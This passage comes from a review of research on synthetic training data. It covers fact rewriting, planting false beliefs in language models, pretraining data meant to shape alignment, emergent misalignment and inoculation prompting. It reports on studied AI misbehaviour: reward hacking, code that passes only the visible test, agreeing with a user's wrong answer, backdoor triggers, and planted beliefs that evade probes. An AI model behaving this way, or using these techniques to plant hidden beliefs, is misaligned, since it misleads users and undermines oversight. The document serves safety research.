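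Han and colleagues found that when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the training text, questions and answers worked better than any kind of document, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' result. They suspect the results differ because Lin and colleagues gave answers without explanations. Their own answers each included a short explanation, and accuracy was poor without it. The two papers also disagree on whether a bigger rewriting model helps. Han and colleagues found that using the 70-billion-parameter model improved the documents considerably but left the questions about as useful. Lin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly less from Active Reading texts written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from its own (62.3 against 66.3 per cent). The papers used different tests, so the disagreement remains open.

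Han and colleagues then trained on equal parts questions and Active Reading documents, both generated by the 70-billion-parameter model. This mixture matched retrieval at 350 million tokens and reached 67.0 per cent at 700 million. Mixing the three kinds of document had hardly helped, so the benefit came from combining documents with questions.

They propose that questions mainly teach a model how to recall, while documents supply the facts. To test this, they replaced the QuALITY questions with questions about LongHealth, an unrelated set of medical records. Adding these to the QuALITY documents still worked better than using the documents alone, so part of what the questions teach carries over to other subjects. Questions about QuALITY worked better still, which suggests that they also teach facts. The comparison counted only tokens based on QuALITY, so the model trained with medical questions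 had more training text overall, which may have contributed to its advantage over documents alone.

A second test compared gradients, the directions in which different texts would change a model's parameters. Gradients for questions from the two collections had a similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction, compared with at most 0.26 for questions and documents from the same collection. This fits the idea that questions teach a common skill, though the shared question format could also produce some of the similarity.

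Han and colleagues made the documents more varied with Focal Rewriting, which adds a question to the Active Reading prompt for the rewriting model to focus on. Active Reading had produced text in many styles but repeatedly covered the same topics. For Marrenby, one prompt might focus on why she worked for free in 1998 and another on how long she lived in Hobart. With Focal Rewriting, the mixture reached 68.2 per cent, and adding retrieval to the trained model raised it to 69.7.

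The full recipe beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. The exception was FinanceBench with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 55.5 per cent from memory and 58.8 per cent with retrieval. Combining the recipe with retrieval gave the best score in all six cases.

### The cost of recall

Smaller models need far more text. From runs of up to 88 million tokens, Han and colleagues estimated how much synthetic text each Qwen3 model would need to match retrieval on QuALITY:

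| Model size | Synthetic tokens per source token |
|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 102 |
| 8 billion | 142 |
| 4 billion | 177 |
| 1.7 billion | 813 |

The source has about 1.6 million tokens, so even the 14-billion-parameter model would need roughly 160 million tokens, nearly twice the number in the longest of these runs. The smallest model would need about 1.3 billion, which is a much longer extrapolation. The computation is modest for a small collection. Han and colleagues estimate that generating 700 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them would take 18.5 hours on one H100 chip running at its theoretical peak speed. Generating the text accounts for about three-quarters of the computation.

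Paraphrases teach less than the other rewrites because they usually keep each fact next to the same facts and in the same order. A question makes the model produce a fact without the sentences that surrounded it in the source. Changes in order, emphasis and task seem to matter more for teaching facts than new wording does.

These rewrites also spread private facts more widely. Epilepsy appears in one sentence of Marrenby's biography, but it would be a named subject in 15 of EntiGraph's 35 texts. To protect Marrenby's privacy, a developer would have to remove epilepsy from the list of entities and check the other texts for mentions of it. Like most of the studies of rewritten web text, these studies don't test for verbatim copying.

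### Planting false facts

The same approach can teach a model something untrue. Safety researchers do this, for example, to build test models with a known false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply models hold such beliefs. They use "belief" to mean that a planted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues began with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false fact is true, including background and consequences. A model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, made Llama less likely to bring up the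 planted fact in unrelated conversations.

One planted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tests covered three aspects of belief:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** Researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
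- **Internal representation.** Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements checked which group the planted fact resembled. A stricter probe looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true facts.

The results depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with. The stricter probes used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
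|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the stricter probe couldn't detect it |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the stricter probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally withstood challenges, but the stricter probe detected it |
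| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge, and the stricter probe detected it |

The model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For most other facts, the model kept to what it had been taught when challenged, and longer reasoning made little difference. When a fact was given only in a prompt, the model often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the parameters directly, with a method designed to change single facts, rarely changed how the model handled related tasks.

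### Consistency matters more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues then tested which qualities of the documents make a model believe a planted fact. They started with poor documents, some of which still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and used a language model to change different qualities. Making the documents consistent with one another and stating the fact more directly strengthened belief considerably. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests.

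Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to write them. At the low end, the documents were plain paraphrases of the original description. Paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but varied documents worked much better on questions about indirect consequences. A developer who tests only direct questions could therefore wrongly conclude that a model can apply a claim when it can only repeat it.

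Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Obvious falsehoods required more documents, and more distinct ones. For one such falsehood, belief fell from 80 to 50 per cent when training repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 once each. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, accounting for around 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

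### Warnings and later tests

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue. The notice weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods, even though the model could recognise the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. However, training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the fact was true did prevent it from believing the fact.

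Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. It also occurred when claims were labelled as fictional. They argue that training favours solutions that represent a claim as true. A model can learn the negation, but further training tends to undo it. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the belief rate still averaged 39.9 per cent across six false claims after the correct fact, such as the real winner of a race, was added.

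Other work questions how deeply models hold planted beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model trained on synthetic documents may still be playing a role, or may hold a belief only in some contexts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a planted belief affects what a model learns next. They trained Llama 3.3 on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (passing a task's tests without doing the task) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view, even under pressure. But when reinforcement learning then taught it to reward hack, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Adding a short instruction during reinforcement learning that said reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment.

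Documents linking reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences did have the intended effect after the same training. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. They used only one model and one training environment, but their result shows that a planted belief can pass the usual tests and still fail to guide what the model learns later.

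Training a model on a falsehood that it only partly accepts may have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 false versions of 12 recorded facts. They generated one dataset with a model told to assert the false version without admitting that it was false, and another with a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The more strongly a probe indicated that the trained model still represented the true fact, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The data from the coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The datasets also differed in wording, so the model's remaining belief in the true fact may not be the only cause. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any of the false datasets, because nothing in them looked harmful.

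A developer can plant a false fact by accident in much the same way. If the fact sheet used to generate forty rewrites of Marrenby's biography has a wrong year, the error would appear in all of them, and nothing else the model has learned about her would make the date implausible. Checking the fact sheet before generating the rewrites therefore matters more than catching an error in one rewrite, which the other thirty-nine would contradict.

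## Rewriting pretraining data to shape behaviour

A disposition such as honesty is harder to specify than a planted fact, which a developer can write down as an exact claim, because an honest model has to act well in situations that no training document describes. Several teams have tried to instil such dispositions by changing the text a model is pretrained on, before it is trained as an assistant.

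### Where a model's idea of an assistant comes from

A web corpus contains the words of judges, salespeople, teenagers and fictional villains, and to predict those words well, a model must learn something about how each kind of speaker behaves. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model should therefore continue as its training text suggests an AI assistant would. That text includes plot summaries of films about murderous computers, research papers on deceptive AI, and chatbot conversations that people have posted online.

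Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a model, before any post-training, draws on when a prompt gives it a role. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, worry that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the pretraining text, with values that nobody chose. If post-training could replace these values completely, the pretraining text would hardly matter. One can test this by giving identical post-training to models with different pretraining text and checking whether they still behave differently.

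### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first was trained on the ordinary text. For the second, a filter removed documents that contained terms such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total. In one set, AI systems took misaligned actions in high-stakes situations; in the other, they considered such actions but chose aligned ones instead.

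The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Tice and colleagues based them on 2,671 of their test scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks on AI safety, so they could check whether any effect extended to those scenarios.

They also made late versions by training the finished ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the results after post-training, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

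| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Negative documents, late | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
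| Positive documents, late | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Before post-training, positive documents cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and the effect was just as strong on the held-out questions. Filtering lowered the rate to 31 per cent, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so this comparison can't isolate the influence of stories about AI misbehaving. Including negative documents throughout training raised the rate to 51 per cent on the main questions and made no difference on the held-out ones.

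Post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference tuning on about 270,000 pairs of answers. It narrowed but did not close the gaps. After the same post-training, the model trained with positive documents still chose the misaligned action about a quarter as often as the ordinary model did.

Unexpectedly, the model with negative documents (third row) was less misaligned after post-training than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But the late negative model doesn't fit this explanation well, since it had also learned about misaligned AI and ended up more misaligned than the ordinary model. It had about a tenth as many negative documents and received them last, and either difference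 could matter. In the model trained on negative documents throughout, misalignment had already fallen sharply over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of negative documents stayed the same. With only one training run per condition, chance could also explain the results.

The safest conclusion for a developer is that positive documents lower this score whenever they appear in training. The effect of negative documents depends on when they appear and what follows them, and nobody has yet explained how.

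### A test that resembles the training documents

The positive documents described AI systems making the choice that the test counts as correct, in situations like those in the main questions. A model could do well on these questions by recalling what AI systems do in such situations, much as a model with a planted fact can answer questions about it. The held-out questions are a better test, but they still resemble the main ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and both present two options and cover the same kinds of risk, such as deception and seeking power.

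Tice and colleagues also tried training text that was less similar to the test scenarios. They had public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI character, such as a cheerful and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. In another set of stories, an invented entity acted on a list of good principles. Both sets did far worse than the documents based on test scenarios. Many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, and the researchers think a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. They also acknowledge that their standard documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. The experiment gives little support to the hope that stories like Odile Marrenby's confession will make a model honest.

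Other measurements suggest that the effect is narrow. On a questionnaire about five broad personality traits, the models hardly differed. Models trained on positive documents scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy before post-training, but post-training removed most of that difference.

The test does detect at least one kind of misalignment unrelated to the documents. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned, and the scores rose steeply for every model. The positive documents gave no protection. The differences between the models remained after harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code.

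Tice and colleagues also ran the test on two released models of about the same size. With the same prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 7.7 per cent of the time and OLMo 3 13.3 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for the model with positive documents. The released models are more capable and had fuller post-training, including a reinforcement-learning stage that Tice and colleagues left out of theirs. Positive documents clearly improve on the experiment's weak baseline, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would improve a strong modern pipeline. They also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

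### Rewriting harmful pages

Adding positive documents leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged, whereas *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the harmful part. The team rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite risky ones in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, to explain why the material is sensitive. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. Pratyush Maini had also led the WRAP experiments on rephrasing web text.

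A rewrite can improve the moral framing of a text and still lose or invent facts. One source was a web page with a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by forum boilerplate. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. Its opening doesn't mention Duluth or 1920, and the child describes people "hanging from trees", a detail that isn't in the caption.

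Maini and colleagues added three other things to the training data. They turned the worst pages, rated 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons. They turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe text, so the model would learn to predict the tag near harmful content. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

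Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models all refused almost every harmful request after safety-focused post-training. Differences emerged only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can make models refuse less often. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after that fine-tuning as the researchers added each ingredient.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
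|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With tags and the search procedure as well | 8.4% |

Compared with the original web text, rewriting lowered the rate by 5.2 points, about a sixth of the total reduction. Refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues describe moral education as bringing the largest gain. The tags and the search procedure brought the largest reduction, but they change how the model generates text as well as its training data. These shares depend on the order of the steps, so rewriting might have contributed more or less if the refusals had come first. The steps also overlap, since the refusal dialogues and moral articles are themselves rewrites of harmful pages.

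Training on only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than training on everything. Maini and colleagues argue that this happens because a model trained without examples of harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and model size to study timing. One model's training included the other material from the start of a 600-billion-token run. Two more trained on safe pages alone until the other material was introduced, after 20 per cent of the run for one and 60 per cent for the other. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

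With ordinary text generation, starting at 20 or 60 per cent usually gave the safest model, and 20 per cent worked best after the mathematics fine-tuning. With the search procedure, starting at once worked best, perhaps because the model then had longer to learn what the tag means. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from having general language skills before it is trained on the safety material. The amount of safety text alone can't explain the pattern, because an earlier start means more of it in total, yet the safest models weren't always those trained on the most.

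Sam and colleagues included one set of models without the tags, but they never tested rewriting and refusals separately. Their study is therefore useful to a developer who wants the full combination, but it provides little evidence about when to introduce rewritten pages alone.

### First-person reflections

Minder and colleagues kept the harmful pages and inserted comments into them. They gave a rewriting model a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the text of a document up to a random point. The model wrote a short first-person reflection, citing any principles that applied. In Marrenby's biography, a reflection inserted after the passage about the faulty valve might read: "I think she was right to tell the parish. If my own work caused the damage, I should say so too." As with any added context, a model trained on the annotated text can still copy the biography itself.

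The researchers added reflections to about 10 per cent of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. They annotated every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 per cent of the training text. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on them throughout pretraining, another only in the last stage, and a third throughout and then again in the last stage. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to match the character in the reflections.

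The main test of values used moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers made-up results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The model trained with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. Adding reflections only in the last stage brought no improvement on the dilemmas, but it did increase resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and by more than adding them throughout pretraining.

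Tice and colleagues had found that documents added late worked almost as well as documents added throughout. The results may differ because of the tests. Tice and colleagues' documents described the situations in the test questions, and a short burst of training may be enough to teach a model the expected answers. Changing its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas may take wider exposure. Scale could also matter. In a smaller run, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage over no reflections was only about 2 points. Minder and colleagues take the greater advantage in the larger run as a reason to try larger models, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

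In the smaller run, they could test some parts of the method separately. With third-person comments or plain summaries, the model followed the constitution only about as well as the baseline, so the benefit didn't come just from inserting extra text. Attaching reflections only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, also weakened the results.

For comparison, they tested the released model from Safety Pretraining. It resisted jailbreaks better than any of their smaller models, but it refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests, while theirs refused 13.6 to 17.2 per cent. When they gave its base model their own post-training, it refused only 17.3 per cent, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Some of the released model's apparent safety may therefore have come from a tendency to refuse requests in general. Safety Pretraining had reported no such problem on a different set of harmless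 requests.

The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on the post-training data. Most of the benefit disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the voice of the reflections. They call this link between pretraining and post-training persona binding. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited particular principles. The model with reflections still cited those principles 21 per cent as often as before, while the ordinary model never did. This means some of what the model with reflections learned in pretraining carried over to its behaviour as an assistant.

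Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened all the models' values, though the models with reflections throughout their pretraining data stayed ahead of the others. Refusals weakened more. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. A developer who fine-tunes a model can apparently avoid much of this damage by repeating a small amount of safety data, which takes far less compute than a new pretraining run.

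### Documents or question-and-answer pairs

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared training on documents with the more obvious way to teach kindness, which is training on conversations in which an assistant gives a kind answer. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary safety training largely ignores it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

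The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on about 2,500 examples, either all documents or all question-and-answer pairs. The documents were reports and policy papers in which institutions find that considering animal welfare leads to better results. Many also state that AI systems trained to be helpful and harmless naturally develop empathy for animals. The question-and-answer pairs showed an assistant responding compassionately. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned assistant 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and invented species, and had another model grade the answers.

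| Further training on unrelated conversations | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large initial lead over the question-and-answer pairs had disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. Even the initial lead is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens with the documents (5.12 million) as with the pairs (0.19 million). The documents were much longer, and the model was trained on every token in them but only on the answers in the pairs.

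The bottom row also shows that unrelated training raised the question-and-answer model's score by 11 points, even though none of it concerned animals. The test evidently measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw the same effect in the base model, whose score rose from 10 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent after ordinary instruction training.

Two other results are more encouraging. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that only praised compassion, as the idea of an alignment prior would predict. A model trained on the animal documents also became more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after some later instruction training.

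Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose effects persisted through post-training. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they started from a finished assistant and Tice and colleagues started from a base model. However, the effect also faded in one experiment where Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base version of Llama. The amount of data is at least as likely a cause, since a few million tokens, learned through a small add-on to the model's parameters, may be easier to overwrite than the 500 million or more that Tice and colleagues used.

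### Filtering words instead of pages

Filtering did worse than rewriting in Safety Pretraining and than positive documents in Alignment Pretraining. Both filters removed whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

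A small classifier marks each token as medical or not. In one version, the model still receives the marked tokens as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the marked tokens. Like scrubbing, this could hide Marrenby's epilepsy and keep her confession. It doesn't use a rewriting model, which could introduce mistakes.

The largest model with placeholders predicted medical articles only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in computation. Token filtering also reduced performance on biology less for the same loss of performance on medicine.

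Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge can still learn to recognise medical questions, even though the model trained only on safe pages was bad at refusing harmful requests. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model with filtered documents refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates.

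They attribute this to the difference between a subject, such as medicine, and an attitude, such as cruelty. Medical text has its own vocabulary, so a model can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Cruel or dishonest text mostly uses everyday words, so a model needs examples to learn what is wrong with it. As this explanation implies, they found that filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another.

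The choice of method depends on what a developer wants to change. Filtering is a more direct way than rewriting to keep a body of knowledge out of a model, since a rewrite that preserves the information would still expose the model to it. The evidence favours giving a model examples when the aim is to influence how it acts. Rathi and Radford expect token filtering to work on stories about misaligned AI too, but they did not test it. The closest evidence is from Tice and colleagues, who combined document filtering with positive documents. This lowered misaligned choices from 9 to 4 per cent before post-training, but only from 9 to 7 per cent after it.

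### The censorship objection

These methods can instil bad values as well as good ones. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) that techniques for removing harmful content work equally well for removing political dissent. Of the methods they review, filtering pretraining data is the most expensive. It is also the most thorough, because a model can't output information it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

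Their evidence comes largely from China, where the rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies remove problematic material from training data and compile lists of banned keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Western models also give censored answers to some extent when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the available text in that script already reflects government control.

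Maini and colleagues answer a version of this objection by saying that safety "is not about censorship" and that rewriting preserves historical facts that a filter would delete. This addresses the complaint about lost information, at least where the rewrites are accurate, but it doesn't settle who chooses the framing. With a few changes, the prompt that turns a caption about a lynching into a lesson on racism could be used to rewrite an account of a massacre as a lesson on public order.

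Tice and colleagues also reply that the danger isn't specific to pretraining, because anyone could use post-training to align a model with bad values. They also consider the harm from negative documents modest compared with the benefit of positive ones. That holds for their main experiment but not for the late documents. Half a billion tokens of those raised misaligned choices from 45 to 73 per cent, and part of the increase remained after post-training.

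Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They call for competition between models, public tests for political bias and suppressed information, and disclosure of training data, at least to independent auditors. They concede that disclosure rules won't help when the state is the censor. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also want developers to disclose changes to pretraining data and to involve more people in choosing the values.

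Rewriting is harder to audit than filtering. A model's blank or confused answer about an event may show that the event was filtered out of its training data, but a model trained on a slanted account can answer fluently. To find the slant, an auditor would need the original pages and the rewriting prompts as well as the finished corpus.

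## Changing the context around fine-tuning examples

A developer can also influence a model's dispositions during fine-tuning by changing only the instruction that comes before the examples. In the best-known method, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to produce the behaviour they want to avoid, then removes it before anyone uses the model. This often works, but the behaviour can return when a user's prompt resembles the instruction.

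### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that revealed this effect, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. In the standard test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model judges the answers.

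Even harmless examples can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found it in GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning the model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. One interpretation is that narrow training of this kind changes the character the model plays as an assistant, and the new character then appears in other contexts too.

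Deleting or correcting the bad examples isn't always practical. Suppose an organ-repair firm wants to fine-tune an assistant on thousands of old emails to customers. The emails contain expert advice, but their writers usually hid the firm's mistakes. Deleting the dishonest emails would remove most of the expertise, and a rewriting model couldn't correct them without knowing what had happened.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

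With inoculation prompting, the firm would keep the emails and put an instruction such as "You hide the firm's mistakes" before each one during training, then leave the instruction out when customers use the assistant. The firm hopes the model will learn to give expert advice in general, but to hide mistakes only when told to.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea with two harmless traits that are easy to count. They had a model rewrite the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these answers, with or without an instruction to show one of the traits. The table shows how Qwen2.5 answered new questions after fine-tuning, when told only that it was a helpful assistant.

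| Trait requested in training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% |

Without an added request, the model mostly learned both traits, so few of its answers fit either column. The model trained with a request for capitals always answered in ordinary Spanish. Requesting Spanish worked less well, although the share of answers in English capitals rose to 75 per cent when the test prompt also told the model to be concise. No training example was in ordinary Spanish or in English capitals.

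Adding a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the fine-tuning examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still showed the narrow behaviour in their training examples, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had pretraining designed to promote alignment. It worked about equally well in all three, so developers can combine it with changes to pretraining text.

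### Learning from flawed data

Tan and colleagues' tests on emergent misalignment show that inoculation can contain a bad trait, but a developer also wants the model to learn something useful from the data. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculation still allows this, using four tasks that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait.

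| Task and model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen 2 7B | Working code | Code that passes only the visible test | With two of four instructions, more correct solutions than before training |
| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Accurate ratings | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
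| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | Correct answers | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Less agreement with most instructions that called the user correct, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | Persuasiveness | Harassment | Less harassment with four of five instructions, and slightly more persuasive replies |

The programming result is striking because every training solution cheated by returning the answer to the visible test. The model could still learn from these solutions how to follow instructions and write valid Python. Wichers and colleagues also tried training the model normally and warning it against the unwanted trait during use, but this usually worked much less well.

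Small changes in wording could greatly change an instruction's effect. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers.

### Choosing an instruction

Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that brought out the unwanted trait most strongly before training usually gave the best protection. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for harassment, and 0.57 for both agreement and cheating by another model, Mixtral. A developer can therefore compare instructions on the original model instead of training a model with each one.

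Their simple theory explains why. After inoculated training, the level of a trait in normal use is roughly

T₀ + k × (T_data − T_prompt),

where T₀ is the original model's normal level, T_data is the level in the training examples, and T_prompt is the original model's level when given the instruction. The factor k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction.

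Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for rudeness, the training examples score 80, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises the model's score to 80. If an instruction to be rude already raises the original model's score to 70, training under that instruction adds only 10 points, so the model scores 20 when the instruction is absent.

The same formula predicts when inoculation will damage a wanted trait. In one test, the examples were playful and brief, and an instruction to be brief let the model learn playfulness but almost no brevity. In another, the examples were empathetic and playful. Inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. An instruction should therefore bring out the unwanted trait and as little else as possible.

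The rule has exceptions. None of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 cheat on programming tasks, but they still protected it. For Mixtral, a sample cheating solution in the prompt didn't make it cheat before training, but still protected it well.

The developer must also know what behaviour to ask for, though a vague description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that appeared only when the user's prompt contained a secret trigger. An instruction that described evil behaviour in response to "an unusual token" largely prevented the trigger from causing misalignment, even though it did not name the trigger or identify the bad examples. A plain request for evil behaviour was much less effective.

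### Less to learn, or a trait tied to the prompt

Tan and colleagues attribute inoculation's effect to reduced surprise. An instruction to be evil makes evil answers more probable, so the loss is lower and training does less to make the model evil in general. The instruction doesn't make the wanted trait much more probable, so the model still has to learn it.

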